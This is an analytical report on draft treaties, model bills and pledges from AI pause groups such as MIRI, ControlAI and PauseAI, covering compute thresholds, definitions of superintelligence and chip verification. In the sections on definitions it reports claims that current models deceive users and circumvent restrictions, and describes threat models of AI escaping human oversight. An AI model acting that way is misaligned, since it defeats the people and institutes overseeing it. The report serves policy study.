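# Draft treaties, model bills and parliamentary pledges written by AI pause and safety groups

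## What these groups draft, and why they do it before a crisis

Several non-profit groups want governments to slow or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and some have written legal texts that would do so. They have produced a draft treaty for the United States and China, a bill for the British Parliament, amendments to other people's bills, and short statements for lawmakers to sign. The groups write these in advance because they think an accident or a shift in public opinion will one day lead politicians to look for something to adopt.

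The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That aim changed when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its three founders, concluded that giving such a machine human values would be a problem in itself, which the field now calls alignment. MIRI holds that alignment is not on track to be solved in time, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until it is. Its staff talk mainly to the US federal government, though MIRI (2025) also reports an invitation to testify to a Canadian parliamentary committee and a talk to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers.

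ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, briefs legislators because it wants countries to prohibit superintelligent AI. It began with British legislators in November 2024. By March 2026, its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026). In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described the group as also active in Germany, Canada and the United States.

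PauseAI, a campaigning network with national branches, asks for a treaty signed by every UN member state. The treaty would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless their safety can be guaranteed (PauseAI, 2024). In evidence to a parliamentary committee, the network's British branch offered ready-made amendments to a cyber security bill (PauseAI UK, 2026).

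### Superintelligence, FLOP and the H100

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody can test the ability of a system that does not exist yet, so a ban based only on this term gives inspectors very little to check. Drafters therefore rely on something they can measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

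A modern AI model is a set of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. It does this by multiplying and adding, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation. FLOP is the total number of these operations in a training run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

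The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, with perhaps three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates it at 990 trillion operations per second and uses it as a unit, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. MIRI's proposed ceiling for a training run is 10²⁴ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed would take about 32 years to reach. A thousand H100s would take less than twelve days, and sixteen, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take two years. MIRI wants every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents to be monitored.

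Chips suit this purpose because they are hard to make in secret. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only ASML produces, as MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement points out. The weakness of FLOP as a legal measure is that it counts the computation used to train a model and does not directly measure what the model can do. The full text of MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that better algorithms and data make a model of any given training size more capable every year. A limit that seems cautious when it is drafted may therefore seem lax by the time it is signed.

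### How far each document stands from law

A draft agreement, such as MIRI's, is a treaty text that a private group has written and no state has adopted. The negotiating states adopt a treaty by settling its form and content, according to the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. They then sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue and obliges it to do nothing in the meantime that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the treaty binds it once in force. In the United States, the Constitution also requires two-thirds of the senators present to agree.

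A model bill is a complete bill that an outside group writes for a legislator to introduce. Anyone can write a US bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce one, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The US Legislative Process* explains. The bill must then get through committee and a floor vote in both chambers before it reaches the president. Party leaders plan most of this, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) warns that many bills do not follow the textbook order. The usual count for 2025 is 61 new laws, but The Fulcrum objects that this misses the many bills that Congress folds into larger ones. A campaigner's text may have a better chance as part of somebody else's bill than as a separate one.

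In Britain the route for outsiders is the private member's bill, which is introduced by a member who is not a minister. ControlAI drafted one and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports. Such a bill goes through the same stages as a government bill: a formal first reading, a second-reading debate on the principle, committee, report and third reading, then the House of Lords and royal assent. But the Commons sets aside only thirteen Fridays a session for these bills, about 65 hours, and the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes how one or two opponents can talk until the time runs out. Stopping them takes the votes of 100 MPs, on a day when most are in their constituencies. If the bill involves new public spending, only the government can move the resolution that lets the committee consider its clauses,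 so ministers can block the bill by not moving one.

MPs and peers introduced 2,516 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 became law, about one in 23, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Three-quarters of the successes came from MPs who had won a place in the annual ballot for debating time. Only five came through the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to speak for a new bill at a busy hour of the day. According to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)*, these bills are often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". An MP needs only a title to introduce one, and the full text can wait until second reading, so a group that hands over a finished bill has done more than the procedure requires.

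A pledge is a public statement that a lawmaker signs, and it has no legal force. A British parliamentarian joins ControlAI's pledge by sending an email, and the group adds their name and photograph to its *Campaign Statement*.

### The case for drafting early

The standard account of why ready-made proposals matter comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of US federal policymaking. He divided the process into three separate streams. In the first, attention moves from problem to problem. In the second, specialists slowly work out solutions, often with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, which covers the national mood, changes of government and whether those in office have a motive to act. Major change becomes possible when all three meet in a "window of opportunity", but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows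 close before anyone uses them. Attention can move on long before a workable policy is ready. Kingdon's advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

Cairney and Zahariadis suggest that policymakers may keep paying attention to a problem only when they know a solution already exists. If so, a draft finished before a policy window opens may also help keep it open.

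The economist Milton Friedman made the same point more bluntly in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He described his job as keeping alternatives alive until the politically impossible becomes inevitable. *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage.

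MIRI's reasoning is similar. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they write that once world leaders are mobilised, "it is essential to have prepared measures for negotiation and rapid adoption". They also give a reason for hurry that is not part of Kingdon's or Friedman's argument. The longer states wait, they argue, the further chips and know-how will spread, until nobody can verify a halt.

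In Britain, a crisis recently removed the usual obstacles to private members' bills. In 2019 MPs voted twice to take over parliamentary time that ministers normally control, and used it to pass two such bills against leaving the European Union without a deal. The bills became law because a majority of the House wanted them badly enough to override the timetable, and a prepared text would have been useless without that majority.

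There is also some evidence that existing laws don't cover AI emergencies. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) says that the closest American measures, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal with routine oversight such as annual safety frameworks and contain no emergency procedure. In Britain, more than ten MPs have backed an amendment, on which ControlAI advised, that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The article's claim that nobody has proposed such legislation is therefore too broad if it extends beyond the United States.

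DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report a long-standing criticism that researchers apply Kingdon's framework loosely and define its terms inconsistently. The framework is good for describing a reform after the event, but a drafter can't use it to predict which crisis will open a policy window or whose draft will be ready when one does.

### Objections

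A government that accepts a campaign's aim may still write its own text. In 2018 a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill against upskirting, the taking of photographs under people's clothing. The government then brought in its own bill, which became law. MIRI more or less accepts that the same applies to treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* opens by admitting that it was not written by policymakers or by people well versed in international law, and says that the international community should draft the actual treaty. On this view, the draft offers definitions, thresholds and inspection rules that officials might use as needed.

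A maximal draft may also be poorly suited to negotiation. In Kingdon's account, most ideas go through "softening" before they are adopted, as specialists trim a proposal until it is feasible, affordable and acceptable to voters and elected officials. MIRI's draft has had little softening. It would forbid new training at a scale that published models had already passed in 2025, and MIRI lists the loss of the American lead in AI among its drawbacks. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty that would pause AI only once government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. That is far easier to ask of a government that is not yet frightened.

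MIRI does not expect states to adopt its text immediately either. The *Summary* sketches a staged path that begins with a joint US–Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. MIRI disagrees with the moderates about timing. A conditional treaty is the better draft if there will be a clear warning of the danger while there is still time to act. MIRI is not confident that there will be, so *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* advises against taking the smaller steps first.

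Others doubt that anyone can write good rules this early. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that while AI's radical effects were still in the future, the right policies were hard to design, even if the will had existed, and that safety advocates settled for measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws. He adds that these measures are not enough. *Radical Optionality* adopts the same caution as a principle, arguing that governments should build strong regulators, give them flexible powers and secure access to information, and leave the detailed rules for later. For the first year or two, this might look much like MIRI's path, in which both countries track their chips and research at home before they agree to any limits.

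These objections give strong reason to doubt that a government will adopt a campaigner's treaty whole, but less reason to doubt that officials in a hurry will borrow from whatever drafts exist.

### Readiness, specificity and political reach

Readiness is the extent to which a text could be adopted as it stands. It depends on whether the annexes are filled in, whether the numbers are firm or labelled as guesses, and whether the bodies that would enforce the rules exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* has low readiness because it leaves most details to annexes that it does not complete and relies on an international agency that states would first have to create. PauseAI UK's proposal to replace "5 years" with "2 years" in a numbered section of a bill could go to a vote immediately. MIRI itself wants "shovel-ready packages" for politicians, but wrote in late 2025 that it was only beginning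 to work on such specifics.

Specificity is how exactly a text defines what is forbidden, who must comply, how compliance is checked, and what the penalty is. A specific text has a threshold or a defined act, a named person or company with a duty, an inspector with powers of entry, and a stated sanction. A text can be specific without being ready. MIRI's, for example, sets a ceiling in FLOP but leaves the monitoring procedure to an annex.

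A text's political reach depends on who with the power to act has signed, introduced, voted for or adopted it. Briefings do not count, because attending one commits a lawmaker to nothing. A signature counts for a little, and for less when the statement is milder than the policy its sponsor wants. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes ControlAI's British statement, which asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and also reports Miotti's call for countries to prohibit superintelligence. Introducing a bill or signing an amendment commits a member to specific wording, and a vote commits the whole chamber. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses "success" only for the last step, when a government chooses one idea over its competitors and formally makes it public policy.

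## Defining what is to be banned

Each of these drafts has to forbid something that nobody has built yet. MIRI's agreement mainly limits the computation used to train a model, while the British and American bills mainly describe the abilities a forbidden system would have. Describing dangerous abilities is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test a model for them until it has been trained. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability, but chose computation because of this problem.

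### MIRI's limits on computation

The agreement defines superintelligence by ability, as an AI so far beyond human thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for this, so the next clause counts any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Only the amount of computation then has to be proved. The draft sets four limits.

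| Limit | What it covers | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | The developer must report the run in advance and wait for approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of an existing model | A ban applies |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | A ban applies |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips that share a site or a fast connection | The chips must go on a register and into a monitored facility |

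The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. MIRI expects models under the ceiling to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and it wants some margin in case algorithms improve. States have agreed to limits below existing levels before, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

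By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so MIRI's draft leaves these models in use and tries to stop anyone from improving them much. It does this by setting a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial run. The draft counts all further training of models older than the agreement as post-training.

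Models trained at around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that level by accident. By monitoring runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could also see whether training methods were improving despite the ban.

The sixteen-chip limit is a compromise that takes account of what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would consider lowering the limit to eight if sixteen proved too generous. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work on the same job, or exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than a home internet connection. Without that rule, an owner could avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several rooms.

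MIRI describes many of these numbers as best guesses that need further study.

### What sixteen chips could do

Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits. In practice chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from one another, so a realistic but optimistic assumption is that they work at half speed, or 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dividing each limit by that rate gives the time an owner would need:

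- 10²² FLOP takes 1.26 million seconds, or about two weeks.
- 10²³ FLOP takes nearly five months.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four years.

MIRI gives times half as long, 7.3 days for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. It assumes 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which an H100 processes twice as fast. The draft counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to 8 bits reaches the ceiling sooner.

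Four years is too long for most people who want to build a forbidden model in secret, but improving a published model is much easier. An owner of sixteen unregistered chips could add nearly 10²³ FLOP of training to a downloaded model in five months, or in ten weeks using 8-bit arithmetic. This would be illegal from the second week, when the unreported run passed 10²² FLOP, but inspectors would have no routine way of detecting it.

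The definitions and the article on training also lack a rule for adding separate runs together. A developer could train a model for thirteen days, stop, and begin a new run on the result, keeping each run under the reporting limit. A finished treaty would need to prevent this.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

As algorithms improve, the operations needed for a given ability fall, by a factor of three each year on the older estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP on the day states sign the agreement becomes much cheaper to build:

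| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²² | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

During the third year, the compute needed to train the model falls below 10²² FLOP, and a developer could build it without telling anyone. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, this takes a little over four years.

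The limit on chips weakens in the same way. To give the same protection after two years, it would have to fall from sixteen H100-equivalents to less than half of one, which is not far above an ordinary gaming computer. Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that if the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be possible or desirable.

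These calculations assume that research continues at its recent pace. The agreement would restrict research into better training methods to make the limits last longer, but no such restriction exists yet, and MIRI chose its ceiling for the algorithms of mid-2025. On the sixfold estimate, an equally strict limit in December 2026 would already require a ceiling of roughly 10²³, a tenth of the figure in the draft.

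Annual averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another jump of that size could make a treaty limit obsolete before the body that sets it meets again.

The draft lets that body lower the limits. The head of its technical staff, the Director-General, can change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. To keep pace with sixfold gains, the Council would have to halve the ceiling about every four and a half months. Two rivals seem unlikely to agree to that for long, especially if one had become better than the other at training efficiently.

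A count of training computation misses some gains in capability. Since OpenAI released its o-series models, developers have made systems more capable by having them compute for longer when they answer, which uses no training computation. The definition of a training run covers processes that adjust a model's weights, so it seems to leave out the computation used to run an older, larger model that writes training data for a new one. Inspectors could refuse to approve that technique in runs above 10²², but nobody would check runs below that level.

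A limit on computation can also prohibit harmless projects. A large model for medical research would break the same rule as a general-purpose one, so the draft lets the technical staff make exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

### The British bill's definition

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Such a system is an artificial superintelligence if it can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definitions set no computation threshold.

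The word "can" means that the definition can cover a system that has harmed no one, and that a company could not defend itself by showing that its system is obedient. The words "because of" require the damage to follow from the system's power to defeat the authorities, so an AI whose only dangerous ability was designing viruses would probably fall outside the definition.

In other respects the definition is broader than its name suggests. It doesn't require the system to be more intelligent than people, or even to be good at more than one thing. A specialised hacking program that adapted to its targets and got past the intelligence services might qualify, although few people would call it superintelligent. The system doesn't have to act on its own either, so one that could do the damage only under a human attacker's direction would still seem to fit. The practical case for this wording is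 that judges have long experience of cases about damage to national security but have never had to compare a machine's mind with a person's.

The bill also restricts precursors, because a ban on finished systems of this kind alone would come too late. One precursor is computing power, which ministers would have to list as a "precursor resource", meaning a measurable and essential input. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what, but the bill sets no limit on how much anyone may use.

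The bill then names four abilities as "precursor skills":

- **Cyberattack** is gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- **Manipulation** is persuading or deceiving people into doing things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that endanger public safety, public health or national security. Speech and other expression that human rights law protects do not count as such acts.
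- **Acquiring money** is obtaining or controlling enough funds, credit or business income to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **Developing high-risk technology** is designing, making, modifying or procuring things that pose a substantial risk to the public, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people.

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently. It still counts as independent if a person merely gives it access or carries out its instructions. Even so, the list covers some ordinary commercial products. An AI agent that ran a profitable online shop with little supervision would arguably have the skill of acquiring money.

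The bill targets work designed to bring about a "material" improvement in an AI system's skill, but does not forbid the system from having that skill. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI, using the evidence reasonably available at the time, would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Ministers could publish test methods and score thresholds, but a court would treat the results as evidence and could still reach a different conclusion.

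This definition is more flexible than a FLOP threshold and does not favor smaller, more efficient models. It is also much harder to apply, because the bill does not give a starting point for the comparison. If a new company trains a model from scratch that is as good at hacking as its competitors' models, one expert might see an enormous increase and another none. A developer could also make twenty small improvements, each too slight to count as meaningful, and end up with a far more dangerous system.

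The last precursor is automated AI research, which the bill classes as an "accelerant". It covers work aimed at having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", including choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing data, and designing chips. An AI has material autonomy if it determines or strongly influences the goals or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

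That last condition leaves a loophole. If a company had an employee approve each stage of a project that its AI had planned, the research would no longer count as autonomous. The section on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the section on automated research has no such wording. In the latter section, the paragraph explaining material autonomy also mistakenly refers to itself instead of the paragraph before it. Both problems could be fixed by changing a few words.

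### Two other definitions by ability

The amendment that would let British ministers shut down data centres in an emergency has a shorter definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covers any AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI says this could be the first definition of superintelligence in any law. A system must be able to do all three things to qualify and, unlike in the bill, must be able to do them autonomously. "International stability" is far vaguer than anything in the bill. That would be a serious fault in a criminal offence, but it matters less in an emergency power, where a minister has to judge quickly anyway.

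In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The second criterion is close to MIRI's definition. The bill's definition is much wider because a system has to meet only one of the two criteria, so a system that outperformed people but posed no threat would still be banned.

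*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, from earlier that month, had an even wider definition. It included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that the leading models of 2026 already match human performance that broadly. The summary did not state whether "human" meant an average adult or the best specialist in each field, which would decide whether those models were legal.

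The American bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These characteristics include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Testing the definitions on a current model

Suppose that in autumn 2026 a company released a leading model it had trained with well over 10²⁴ FLOP. The model can write software and find security flaws with little supervision, and the company's researchers use it every day.

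PauseAI's proposal would cover general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Deciding whether it covers smaller models would be difficult, because that requires an agreed measure of "more powerful".

Under MIRI's agreement, the company could keep running the model in a monitored data centre. It could not train a successor of the same size or use more than 10²³ FLOP on an update. Inspectors would examine the training code and the company's chip use, then judge compliance mostly by arithmetic.

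MIRI's draft allows existing models to keep running, but this depends on a judgement that may now be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, and that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that progress in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On that evidence, MIRI's draft needs to add a rule on the use of existing models.

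The outcome under the British bill is less certain. To convict the company of building a superintelligence, prosecutors would have to show that the model can seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities. They might have test results showing that it can break into well-defended networks, but the company's experts would reply that finding flaws falls far short of making the police or the army ineffective. The company would probably win that argument today.

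It would have more trouble with its next model. Programming skill carries over to hacking, so almost any model that is better at programming is also likely to be better at hacking. The bill covers this by requiring ministers to make rules about abilities that could indirectly bring gains in a precursor skill. If ministers wrote those rules strictly, a bill that nominally restricts four skills would stop most progress in general-purpose AI. ControlAI might welcome that result, but an MP reading the list of skills could easily miss it. The bill does make ministers explain to Parliament why their rules go no further than the risks require.

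The kill switch amendment would probably not cover the model, because nobody has shown that any model can do all three things the amendment lists. A minister would have to make the decision during an emergency, with whatever intelligence was available.

### Does the American bill ban AI already in use?

In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the American bill would outlaw systems that companies are already selling. The argument depends on the bill's list of six precursor characteristics, defined as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

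Schlangen then quotes the press release announcing the bill, in which the sponsors warned that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, today's models have at least two of the six characteristics, and the bill bans them. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether METR's doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualification.

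The bill's inclusion of deceiving humans as a characteristic makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban of their own, cite evidence that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, so the bill, read literally, could cover almost every capable chatbot. Casar has said that it would not pause all AI systems, but the wording that Reason quotes does not clearly support that.

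Schlangen's broader complaint is that the bill punishes what a system could do, whether or not it has done any harm. This part of the case is weaker, because governments already forbid people to keep explosives or dangerous pathogens without a licence, even if they have harmed no one. The campaigners also believe that with superintelligence there may be no chance to legislate after the harm.

The best reply to the main objection is that the sponsors mean the bill to cover today's systems. They introduced it because they think companies are already losing control of what they build, and Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let those companies make their products more advanced. A list of warning signs would be little use if no existing system showed any of them. Sanders and Casar's summary also suggests a milder remedy than banning every model that does. The new federal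 agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the summary mentions destruction only for superintelligence. A company whose model had learned to hack might therefore be able to keep the model after removing that ability.

This answers the charge that the sponsors made a mistake, but the wording is still too broad. A ban on possession covers a person who downloaded an open model last year as well as the company that trained it. The phrase "could lead to" sets no minimum, and almost any advance in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. Unless the rest of the law told people how to comply before the ban took effect, many would immediately become offenders.

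The other drafts offer ways to avoid this problem. MIRI's draft separates models that existed before the agreement from later ones, and ControlAI's restricts improvements in a skill but not existing skills. The American bill could similarly set a date and ban systems more capable than those available then, though someone would still have to test models from before and after that date.

Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the present bill uses that term once and never defines it. The British section on automated AI research is the most detailed definition by any of these groups, and it would be an obvious starting point for a narrower American bill if its two faults were corrected.

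## Writing a treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty has to define what states may not build. It also has to settle who checks compliance, who decides that a state has cheated, and what the other states may do about it. The first drafts left most of these questions to later talks. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 tries to answer all of them, so critics have much more to object to.

### Drafts from 2023 to 2025

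*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which later papers also credit to Akash Wasil, is an early draft that borrows from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States would regulate large training runs, ban the largest, and report any "large concentrations" of advanced chips, a phrase the text doesn't define. They would promise only to negotiate in good faith on inspections and an international agency. The treaty would take effect sixty days after the second ratification, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force.

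In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil planned for most of the major AI powers to sign their proposed treaty within twelve months of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no state has signed it.

The Existential Risk Observatory thought that many politicians would find an immediate pause too demanding. In a November 2024 article in TIME, it proposed a conditional treaty that would halt unsafe training only once public AI safety institutes judged that AI was too close to escaping human control. A developer could continue training if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

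*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned this idea into a list of provisions. The institutes would set a compute threshold, and public bodies would test every model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the project. The decision to pause therefore depends on the tests, but Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Their treaty also doesn't specify what result should trigger a pause.

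MIRI published its first draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposed an International Superintelligence Agency similar to the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agency would have a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A simple majority could send inspectors to a suspected site. By November, MIRI had replaced this proposal with one much closer to a deal between two governments.

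### A council of two

The November agreement has fifteen articles and puts an Executive Council in charge. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. It approves inspections, sets the budget and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which keeps the registers, writes the detailed rules and coordinates inspectors. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other countries may join the agreement. The Council may invite some of them to its debates or make them members, but only members can vote.

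Scher and colleagues chose this design because the two countries lead in AI and because a small council can change the rules quickly. They also assume that neither government would rely on an international agency's findings, so each would run its own verification through its intelligence services. The Technical Body would share everything it learned with both.

The precedents are the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which relied on Washington and Moscow to check on each other. Those treaties limited the weapons of the countries that ran them, whereas MIRI's treaty would also bind companies in France, Japan and India under rules that two other governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because members could keep using AI chips under supervision while outsiders would find it very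 hard to buy them. Sanctions might persuade the remaining countries to join.

Taiwan is a special difficulty because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips. But the IAEA keeps what it learns confidential, whereas the Technical Body would have to share whatever it discovered about Taiwan's chip factories with Beijing, which claims the island.

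### Moving the chips into monitored sites

Each member would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. The member would then send the Technical Body a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

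Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was and have monitoring equipment added. According to MIRI, a well-funded university laboratory has about sixteen H100s, so a laboratory with slightly more than that would probably have to send its chips to a larger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

The authorities would begin with the largest clusters. The timetable in the agreement's appendix is based on how quickly a cluster of each size could reach the limit for a training run. The times below use MIRI's assumption that clusters run 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

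| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When it should be on the register |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors should therefore reach all but the largest clusters at about the time each could finish a forbidden run. This timetable is sensible, but it contradicts the agreement's 120-day deadline for finding and moving everything, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

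To find the chips, officials would compare owners' declarations with the sales records of Nvidia, Dell and other suppliers. Satellites can detect a big data centre's substations and waste heat. Because someone could hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants. To find small clusters, officials would rely more on buy-back offers, informers and sting operations against smugglers.

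The chip register is modelled on START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were, then carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Missiles and bombers are far easier to count than chips, which companies sell by the hundred thousand and smugglers already trade. MIRI's team thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough to break the training limit in an afternoon if somebody gathered them in one place. With that much doubt about how many chips a rival started with, neither side could be confident that the other's register was complete.

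### Checking factories and data centres

The agreement would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally be allowed to sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rules for chip-making machines are stricter, because a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. Each transfer of these machines would need the consent of the whole Council. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

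For thirteen years the INF Treaty let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. An AI chip is small enough to carry out of a factory in a bag, and its casing reveals little about what it can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes inspection harder. They rely on the small number of factories and on features by which an expert can identify an AI chip, such as an unusually large amount of fast memory. They leave the inspection method to an annex.

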